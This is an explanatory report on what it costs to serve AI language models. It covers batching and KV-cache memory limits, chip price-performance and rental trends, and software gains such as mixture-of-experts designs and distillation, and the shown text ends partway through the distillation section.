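# Algorithmic and hardware progress in the cost of running AI models, with forecasts to 2030

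## What does it cost to serve an AI model?

Inference, or serving, means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training comes first and sets the model's parameters, the billions of numerical weights that determine its output. A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Erdil (2025) judged in *Inference economics of language models* that the accumulated cost of inference had already reached the initial cost of training, and in some cases passed it.

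The cost of using a model for a given task has fallen fast. Chips do more computing per dollar, models and serving software need less computing for the same result, and competition leads sellers to accept thinner margins. A single price cut can reflect all three, and separating them requires knowing roughly what the seller pays for.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about four characters of English, and sellers usually bill by the million tokens. A model answers a prompt in two stages. In the reading stage, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the writing stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

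The arithmetic needed to compute a token is easy to estimate in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Each parameter used contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many current models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's blackboard lecture *Reiner Pope*, the chip designer Reiner Pope gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with about 700 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Each token therefore takes about 74 billion FLOP, compared with 1.4 trillion if all the parameters were active.

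Arithmetic limits how fast a model reads, but memory often limits how fast it writes. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it, and during writing it has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip (GPU), can do about 10^15 FLOP per second and move 3.3 terabytes per second out of its memory. Suppose it holds a model of 40 billion parameters at one byte each, all of them active. Fetching them takes 12 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.08 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, find this imbalance across the whole range of AI chips. Fetching data also uses far more energy than computing with it. Fetching one 64-bit number from off-chip memory takes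 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few for an operation on the chip.

The weights are not the only thing to fetch. For every token already in the conversation, the system stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, so that it need not recompute them at each step. This store is the KV cache, and the chip normally reads all of one user's cache for each token it writes for that user. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, with numbers stored in two bytes each, as

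2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

where the first three quantities after the initial 2 are features of the model's design. The cache thus grows in step with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its weights and sell access to it), the formula gives 1.3 gigabytes at a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000, next to 140 gigabytes of weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has an older design that stores far more per token. At 128,000 tokens, a length it was never able to handle, its cache would come to 618 gigabytes and dwarf the 350 gigabytes of weights.

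### Many users at once

Providers get around the memory problem by fetching each weight once and applying it to a batch of many users' requests. Pope compares the schedule to a train that departs about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, while the others take the next one. He says that serving a model without batching can cost a thousand times more.

Erdil's simplest model shows why. For a model on a single chip with short prompts,

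chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the memory speed in bytes per second and C the computing speed in FLOP per second. The left-hand term is the time spent fetching weights, which shrinks as more requests share it. The right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic, which must be done separately for each request. The two terms are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 300 requests for an H100 with two-byte numbers. Beyond that point, a bigger batch saves nothing and makes everyone wait longer. A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch because the chips must fetch nearly all its parameters, while each token uses only a few of them. For DeepSeek's design, Pope multiplies the 300 by eight, which gives about 2,400.

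In practice, batching slows answers down well before the balance point, because the chip also has to read a separate KV cache for each request, and requests have to queue. On the simple account above, batching up to that point would add no time, because the chip has to fetch the weights anyway. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the slowdown on an H100 rented at $6.98 an hour and running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 512-token prompts and 256-token answers. Cost here is rent divided by output tokens.

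| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token | Time per later token, slowest 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 38 ms | 7 ms |
| 10 | $0.79 | 49 ms | 12 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 114 ms | 38 ms |
| 50 | $0.32 | 418 ms | 71 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2,561 ms | 76 ms |

The same model on the same chip costs 24 times as much per token when traffic is light as when it is heavy. Most of the saving from heavier traffic comes before delays get bad. A service that must give 99% of its users a first token within 300 milliseconds, and later ones within 50, can handle at most 25 requests per second, at a cost 18% above the lowest possible rate. For a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, meeting the same limits cost 91% more than the lowest rate. Patil switched off several common cost-saving techniques, such as reusing the stored results of repeated prompts, so a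 well-run service would do somewhat better than these figures.

Sellers can also charge more for speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of serving hardware, describe a trade-off between interactivity (tokens per second for one user) and throughput (tokens per second per chip, over all users). Throughput largely determines the cost. In 2026, some coding assistants sold a fast mode at six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, which comes mainly from smaller batches. A very slow mode would save much less, because once the batch is large, the remaining cost is the arithmetic and cache reading for each user, and longer waits don't reduce it.

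Spreading one model over more chips also increases speed, up to a limit. In theory, eight times as many chips could generate tokens four times as fast at twice the cost per token, and this scaling could continue indefinitely. In Erdil's fuller model, communication between chips limits the speed, because they have to exchange partial results several times in every layer and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries. Extra memory speed has limited effect for the same reason. *Inference economics of language models*, Epoch AI's summary of the Erdil paper it published, gives the rule of thumb that speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth increases speed by about 26%.

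Each model therefore has a curve of speed against cost rather than a single cost per token. Erdil estimates that a sensible operating point for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights is 83 tokens per second at $0.70 per million output tokens, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour. The cost would be about $0.11 per million if the arithmetic units were never idle. Reading prompts comes much closer to that minimum cost than generating output does, so he expects input tokens to cost about a third as much as output tokens. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024 had roughly that ratio.

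### The cost of a task as a product

All this compresses into a rough formula:

cost of a task = active parameters × 2 × tokens per task × price per FLOP ÷ utilisation

Price per FLOP is the chip's rent divided by the maximum number of floating-point operations it could perform in the rental period. Utilisation is the share of that maximum achieved in practice. The price charged to customers is the serving cost divided by one minus the seller's margin, which is the share of the price the seller keeps after paying for serving.

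In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a model with 40 billion active parameters runs on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, has a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 30% utilisation.

- One token takes 2 × 40 billion = 8 × 10^10 FLOP.
- The chip does 0.3 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 3,750 tokens per second.
- In an hour that makes 13.5 million tokens for $2, or about $0.15 per million.

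A task of 10,000 tokens then costs about $0.0015 to serve, and a seller with a 50% margin charges $0.003 for it. The 30% corresponds to serving about 45 users at once, assuming the one-byte weights from before and ignoring the KV cache. With one user, the same chip would generate 82 tokens per second, at $6.73 per million tokens.

Real systems give similar results. Patil's H100 at full load did about 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, again 30% of 10^15, counting both the tokens read and those written. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports the figures DeepSeek published for one day of its service in early 2025. The system took in 608 billion input tokens, looked up 342 billion of them in a stored cache, and wrote 168 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072, or $0.20 per million for the 434 billion tokens that the chips had to compute. The formula gives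 that cost for 37 billion active parameters at a utilisation of about 20%.

Better hardware lowers the price per FLOP. Faster memory can also raise utilisation, since the arithmetic units spend less time idle. Algorithmic progress, in the broad sense that includes training data and serving software, affects more terms in the formula. It can reach the same result with fewer active parameters or fewer tokens, raise utilisation, and use shorter number formats that the same chip processes faster. Tokens per task can also rise, because a model that reasons at length before answering writes many more of them. Competition cuts the seller's margin. It can also lower the rent, and therefore the price per FLOP, without a new chip, because the $2 already includes other companies' profits. Erdil, when comparing chips, assumed that a third of the rental price was the cloud provider's markup.

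### Where the product fails

The formula treats arithmetic as the seller's only direct cost and accounts for everything else through utilisation. That works for short prompts and busy chips, but works badly for a mixture-of-experts model limited by memory speed. Patil ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, on the same chip as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Going by active parameters, it should have been 2.7 times as fast. With 16-bit numbers it was 15% slower, because all 30 billion parameters have to sit in memory and directing tokens to the right experts takes extra work. With 8-bit numbers it was 14% faster.

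Long contexts raise the cost of serving more, because batching spreads the cost of fetching weights across users, but each user has a separate KV cache. *HiKV* (2026), which proposes a way to handle the cache more efficiently, shows that for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in long-context use, the cache's share of memory traffic rises from about 20% with one request to over 90% with 64. Erdil calculates the resulting cost for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, all of them active. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the chip reads 36 gigabytes of cache for each token it writes. With a chip that costs $2 an hour and reads 3.3 terabytes per second, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens, whatever the batch size. The formula would have given $0.46 at 30% utilisation.

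Model design changes this a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of the size of Mistral's per token, but this requires extra arithmetic that the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter doesn't count. In such models, the extra arithmetic can become the main constraint at contexts as short as ten thousand tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* shows this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a similar design, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Bigger batches keep helping until about 870 users share the rack when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, but only until 130 do when prompts are 25,000 tokens long.

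Price per FLOP is a questionable measure of hardware because it leaves out memory, which made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory, sold at the same price, looks twice as good by FLOP per dollar but may generate long answers hardly any faster.

### Cost and price

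A seller's prices can differ greatly from its costs. Had DeepSeek billed every token that day at the list price of its R1 model, it would have taken in $562,027, more than six times its chip rent. The profit would be 545% of cost, the figure DeepSeek gives, or 85% of revenue, which is the usual meaning of margin. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the same percentage for Anthropic, based on the company's October 2026 prospectus. A company-wide margin depends on which costs the accountants subtract from revenue, so it does not convert directly into a markup per token.

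Outsiders mostly guess at what closed models cost to serve. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of the price of its GPT models as margin, while Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times as expensive as Kimi K2.6. If the guess is right, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to serve, and the rest of the price difference is margin.

Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to cost, because any company with chips can host one and undercut the others. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT therefore use the lowest price among all hosts of an open-weight model as a proxy for its cost. Erdil's estimates offer some support for this, since hosts of two Llama models appeared to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The proxy is still imperfect, because hosts choose different speeds and a cheap offer may be a slow one. The distinction between price and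 cost matters for forecasts because competition stops lowering prices once they reach cost, while technical progress can continue to lower both.

### Three yardsticks, and how to convert rates

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may have any of three quantities in mind.

Fixed-model cost is the cost per token of running a model of a given size. Because the number of active parameters is constant, this cost changes only with the price per FLOP, utilisation and number format. Fixed-ability price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. It can fall much faster, because a smaller model may replace a larger one and because the price includes the seller's margin, which can also shrink. Total spending is price multiplied by use, so it can rise while the other two fall. Epoch AI cites estimates that the number of tokens processed, at Google and worldwide,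 has been growing about tenfold a year. If use grew tenfold in a year while the average price per token fell to a third, users would spend 3.3 times as much.

Sources also express rates of change in different ways. The annual reduction factor is the starting price divided by the price a year later, so 2× means the price halves. Over n years, the annual factor is the nth root of the total reduction, so a tenfold fall over five years is 10^(1/5), or 1.58× a year. This is the same as a fall of 37% a year, or a halving about every 18 months.

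Gains in performance per dollar are easy to mistake for equal falls in price. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, the price of the same work falls by only 23%, because the new price is 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of the old one. The gap compounds, so after five years a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar makes the work 3.7 times cheaper, while a 30% yearly fall in price makes it 6 times cheaper.

Gains from separate sources of progress multiply rather than add. If better hardware cut costs by a factor of 1.3 a year, models and software would have to cut them by another factor of 1.22 (1.58 ÷ 1.3) for a total of 1.58. Each source's share of the fall is therefore calculated with logarithms, and hardware's share would be log 1.3 ÷ log 1.58, or about 57%.

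## How fast does better hardware lower the cost?

The hardware factor of 1.3 in that example comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, which estimates that leading data-centre chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, prices a chip by dividing the release price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusting for inflation.

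Hobbhahn and colleagues found a somewhat faster rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). They collected 47 chips that researchers commonly used in machine-learning experiments from 2010 to 2023, and could compute price-performance for 33 of them. Computing per dollar grew 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years (90% interval: 1.6 to 2.9 years). For general-purpose GPUs, it doubled every 2.5 years. They spread each chip's release price over two years of use. For chips that were not for sale, such as Google's, they used the cloud rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit. They counted only 32-bit arithmetic, which understates the performance of chips designed for AI, because those run much faster with shorter numbers.

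### Epoch AI's newer figure

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the price of computing has fallen 1.49× a year since 2023, so the amount a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Rahman's estimate is 1.3× a year.

Part of the jump comes from a change of method. Rahman priced chips at release, while the newer calculation is based on what buyers spend. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid in constant dollars. The average therefore changes when buyers switch chips. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

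So the 49% depends largely on a single change of hardware generation, and its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%. Computing per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 between the first quarter and the last. Those two quarters alone imply growth of 40% a year, which is lower than the fitted 49% because the first quarter lies above the trend line.

The mix of sellers also affects measured computing per dollar. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. It prices Nvidia's chips at the sale price, which includes Nvidia's large margin. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e does 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, the best Blackwell chip in the data. A customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, so would not get the whole saving.

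A comparison over nine years does support the higher rate. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much computing. That is 37 times as much computing per dollar, a gain of about 49% a year. On paper, then, computing per dollar has improved by 30% to 50% a year, depending on the chips, prices and years chosen.

### From computing per dollar to tokens per dollar

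All these figures use the maximum speed on the specification sheet, which only partly determines the cost of serving. The table compares the GB300 with the H100, which Nvidia released in October 2022. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, and the last column divides by that ratio.

| What is compared | GB300 relative to H100 | The same, per dollar of purchase price |
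|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| Computing speed with 8-bit numbers | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× | 2.2× |
| Computing speed × bits per number (Epoch AI's measure) | 3.8× | 2.3× |
| Computing speed, 4-bit on the GB300 and 8-bit on the H100 | 7.6× | 4.6× |
| Modelled serving capacity for long agent tasks | 25× | 15× |

One new chip can thus look 1.5 times or 15 times as good per dollar as the old one.

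The differences in the middle rows come from number formats. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more fit on a chip, and shorter numbers take less time to fetch from memory. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that, compared with 32-bit numbers, chips ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit and 18 times as fast with 4-bit. Part of this gain came from dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. At the usual pace of doubling every 2.3 years, chips would take about seven years to become 8 times as fast.

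Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a format with half the bits and twice the speed gets the same score. The GB300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, so its 4-bit score is still 50% higher. Operators benefit from the 4-bit speed only if their model still works well with 4-bit numbers.

Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic for a long time. In the sample up to 2023, memory capacity and speed both doubled about every four years. Improvement has since sped up. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, finds that Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, has 11 times the memory speed and at least 56 times the low-bit computing speed of its 2020 A100. Memory speed per chip therefore grew about 49% a year, but this figure doesn't account for chip prices.

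Memory speed also improves unevenly. According to Epoch AI's listed specifications, the GB300 does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the GB200, but reads its memory no faster. Since the GB300 seems to cost about 13% more, it provides less memory speed per dollar.

The factor of 25 in the last row comes from an index by Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the index's results for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps and builds up a long context. Neither arithmetic nor memory speed accounts for the factor of 25, and much of the advantage comes from the links between chips. Nvidia connects GB300s in groups of 72, and on the index, chips of the same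 generation have 1.9 times as much capacity each in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

Larger groups of chips have room for bigger batches, so each fetch of the weights serves more users. For example, the weights of Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model from the previous section, take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for KV caches. That is enough for about 31 users with 128,000 tokens of context each, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and needs only one copy of the weights, so it has room for about 4,500 such users, or 63 per chip.

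The factor of 25 is still a modelled result for work that suits the newer system. A small model with short prompts fits on one H100 and gains little from the links, so the first rows of the table are a better guide to its cost. It may not need an H100. Nexithon Technologies cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business that Nvidia's L40S chip delivers about 70% of the H100's throughput for 57% of its cost.

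For long agent tasks, though, FLOP per dollar has clearly understated progress. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6× over the same year, so serving capacity per unit of computing capacity rose 77%.

Some chips, such as those from Cerebras and Groq, depart further from the standard GPU by building memory into the processor itself. This memory is far faster to read, but there is little room for it. Cerebras now serves models for OpenAI, and Nvidia took over Groq's team in a $20 billion deal, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

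*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivers up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Every chip ran the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 397B in 8-bit precision on single-turn requests. A 50% gain is as large as that from a typical year of hardware progress, and a buyer could get it by changing supplier.

### What chip makers claim

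Makers advertise much larger savings. Nvidia claims that GB300 racks cut the cost per token by up to a factor of 35 compared with Hopper, the generation of the H100. That maximum applies to low-latency serving, where each user gets fast answers (Bacudo, 2026, *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*). On a benchmark of coding agents, Nvidia claims a saving of up to a factor of 10 compared with the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Both claims draw on SemiAnalysis' benchmarks, but Nvidia chose which data points to quote.

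Comparing systems at a high speed per user favors the new one, because the old one can reach that speed only with tiny batches, if at all. In an extreme case, Nvidia promises that its Vera Rubin generation will deliver up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when running DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in the industry's MLPerf tests of September 2026. Throughput per megawatt and speed are different measures, but most of the gap between 30 times and about 2 times must come from the choice of operating point.

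*AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports AMD's claim that racks of its new MI455X chip produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's. AMD supports this with a speed result for DeepSeek-R1 in an offline test, where no user is waiting and batches can be as large as memory allows. AMD's chip has 432 gigabytes of memory, so this test favours it, just as the fast-answer tests favour Nvidia's racks. For estimating the cost of a fixed model, such claims are upper bounds that apply to a particular model, speed and number format.

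### Energy

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than computing per dollar. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that 32-bit FLOP per second per watt doubled every 3.0 years (90% interval 2.7 to 3.3), or 26% a year, for 43 of the chips in their sample. They used each chip's rated power, not measured consumption. Shorter number formats have raised performance per watt well beyond this 32-bit trend.

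Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving a model. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses 7 cents of electricity an hour. Doubling that to allow for cooling and the rest of the server gives 14 cents, about 5% of the $2.74 an hour that an H100 rented for in October 2026. Halving the energy per token would therefore cut the cost of serving by 2% or 3%.

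Power matters more as a limit on output than as a cost. An operator whose site has a fixed grid connection can sell more tokens only by producing more per megawatt, so it will pay extra for chips that make this possible. This is why Nvidia advertises throughput per megawatt so prominently.

### Purchase price, cost of ownership and rent

The serving formula can use the purchase price, the cost of ownership or the rent. The purchase price covers the chip, or the chip with its share of a server. Cost of ownership adds networking, buildings, power, staff and the cost of capital, spread over the equipment's working life. SemiAnalysis' benchmark divides the cost of ownership by output to get dollars per million tokens, as Tom's Hardware explains. Rent is the hourly market price, which can be far above or below the cost of ownership.

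An H100 bought for $26,000 and used continuously for four years costs $0.74 an hour for the chip alone. If it lasts only two years, it costs $1.48 an hour. Halving the assumed lifespan therefore raises the hourly cost by the same factor that nearly two years of technical progress at 49% a year would lower it.

Purchase prices of existing chips have fallen slowly. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, about 7% less each year. Nearly all the improvement in computing per dollar came from newer chips.

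Rents did not follow the technical trend. In 2025, Erdil and DeepSeek both assumed $2 an hour in their calculations. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 for an H100, and the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The size of the increase is uncertain because the $2 figure was not a market average.

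Even a flat rent would be surprising, because once newer chips do the same work for less, owners of older chips should have to lower their rents to find customers. If the H100's rent had fallen in line with a 49% yearly gain, it would have dropped from $2 in early 2025 to about $1 by October 2026.

Scarcity is the likely reason. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year, far more slowly than the use of tokens. When every available chip has a buyer, owners of old chips don't have to cut their prices to match the savings from new ones. Companies renting H100s have therefore had no net savings from better hardware since 2025, and may be paying more for the same computation. Companies that bought Blackwell chips at the prices Epoch AI records did get the savings, and could keep them as profit.

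It is hard to tell whether the shortage is ending. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that GPU rents rose that month, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus over roughly the same weeks. The two articles may cover different chips or contract lengths. If the surplus lasts, rents could fall quickly towards the cost of ownership, and renters would get several years of delayed savings at once.

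Memory also limits how far chip prices can fall. It accounts for most of the component cost, so high memory prices in a given year can outweigh the savings from cheaper arithmetic. The EconoTimes report for November found that some storage prices rose while others fell, which gives no sign of a general decline.

### Limits up to 2030

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, Blackwell systems began selling in volume in late 2024, and Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production in 2026. If a new generation still arrives every two years, two more will follow Rubin by 2030, although the second would barely have reached data centres by then.

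Physical limits already constrain how those generations can improve. A lithography machine can print a single chip of at most 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips reached that size years ago. Clock speeds showed no significant change between 2010 and 2023. Makers can still join several pieces of silicon in one package, but the buyer pays for every piece, so a larger package barely raises computing per dollar. Transistor counts in the 2023 sample grew 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. Computing speed grew faster, so the rest came from better design.

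Growth in hardware performance has slowed sharply before. Peake recalls a lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson showed that the speed of ordinary processors on a single task grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018. Further gains came from specialised chips, such as Google's first TPU, which ran neural networks at 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and with 80 times the energy efficiency. A new design can bring large gains after an older one reaches its limit, but nobody can predict when.

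Several of the recent gains are hard to repeat. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers halved their size twice, and it can be halved at most twice more, down to a single bit. Moving from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 removed a bottleneck for today's large models, and larger groups would help them less. An operator who runs a model in 4-bit on a rack of 72 chips already has both savings.

For a model of fixed size, the main remaining sources of hardware savings up to 2030 are denser transistors, faster memory and lower chip margins. Based on the first two, Rahman's 1.3× a year is a safer assumption than 1.49×. Lower margins could add a one-off saving, given how much more computing Google gets for its money by paying cost price. Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, so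 Nvidia's customers increasingly have an alternative.

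## Which changes to models and software lower the cost?

Changes to models and software can reduce the number of active parameters a task needs, the number of tokens it uses, or the chip time per token at a given model size. All three lower the fixed-ability price, but only reducing chip time per token lowers the fixed-model cost.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that changes to models and software together lower the price of a fixed ability by about 3× a year. The estimate is the fall in prices that remains after removing the effects of competition and hardware, so it doesn't show which techniques were responsible. Forecasters need to know which ones were, because developers can repeat some of these gains but can make others only once.

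### Fewer active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store a lot while doing little arithmetic. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters for every token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the saving using more than 300 trained models. It divides the training computation a dense model needs to reach a given prediction error by the computation a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same error. If both models train on the same amount of text, this ratio is also the ratio of their arithmetic per token, so it applies to serving as well.

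In one test, researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with a seventh of the arithmetic. The saving grew as the active share of the experts shrank and as training compute increased.

The sparse model does a seventh of the dense model's arithmetic, but it doesn't necessarily cost a seventh as much to run. It takes up nearly three times as much memory, and Patil's test of Qwen3-30B-A3B showed that much of the advantage can disappear on a single chip. In the price data that Gundlach and colleagues collected, mixtures of experts make up much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high cost, but dense models are still better value at the lowest accuracy. The mixtures of experts were often newer and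 had other improvements too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Developers can also make a small model better by training it for longer. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens of text, while serving takes 2 × N per token. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, relates these to the model's prediction error L:

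L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. A smaller N raises the middle term, and a larger D can compensate by lowering the last term. But once the middle term alone reaches the permitted error, no amount of text will help.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much developers can reduce inference compute by using more compute in training. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer could cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 by using about 16 times more training compute. Pruning, which repeatedly removes a model's smallest weights and retrains it, cut inference compute about tenfold for about 5 times more training compute in the largest image models they examined. Across techniques, they expected that most tasks would allow at least a tenfold cut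 in inference compute in exchange for 10 to 100 times more training compute. They also warned that techniques working in the same way interfere with each other, so combining them usually saves less than the product of their separate savings.

Whether the extra training saves computing overall depends on how much people use the model. If a developer multiplies training computing by k to cut the computing per served token tenfold, the extra training is (k − 1) × 6 × N × D and the saving per served token is 0.9 × 2 × N. The developer breaks even after serving about 3.3 × (k − 1) × D tokens, which is 30 times the original training text if k is 10 and 330 times if k is 100. For a model first trained on a trillion tokens, with the traffic DeepSeek had in early 2025 (434 billion computed tokens a day), that would take ten weeks in the first case and two years in the second. Serving usually achieves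 lower hardware utilisation than training, so the real break-even would come sooner.

The Chinchilla law recommends roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Popular models are trained well past that point, so developers have already made much of this trade. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that the trade works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and that returns diminish beyond it.

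MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later checked the exchange rate in the opposite direction, comparing two models, one with a tenth of the other's training computing. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens and the larger one needed 111,300. That factor of 14 is within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for this direction. But their range is for computing, not tokens, and the smaller model probably uses less computing per token, so the comparable factor is probably below 14.

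Better training data can also let a smaller model match a larger one. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares the company's new small model with the much larger V4-Pro, before either was tuned for use. The two were about equal in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the small one scored 5% to 10% higher on tests held back from development. It has a third as many parameters in total, and uses 16 billion for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to better data, but it also changed the design and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, so the share due to data is unknown.

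### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's answers. Then it writes its own answers, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each possible next token towards the teacher's. The second phase corrects the kind of mistakes the student makes, and does so at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives only a single score for the whole answer.

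This makes distillation a quick way to improve a small model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion. The student's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong school students, rose from 10% to over 41% within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning alone reached about 25% in the same number of updates, and 35% after 240.

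Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. These scores give some indication of how much smaller a student model can be than its teacher.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
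| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

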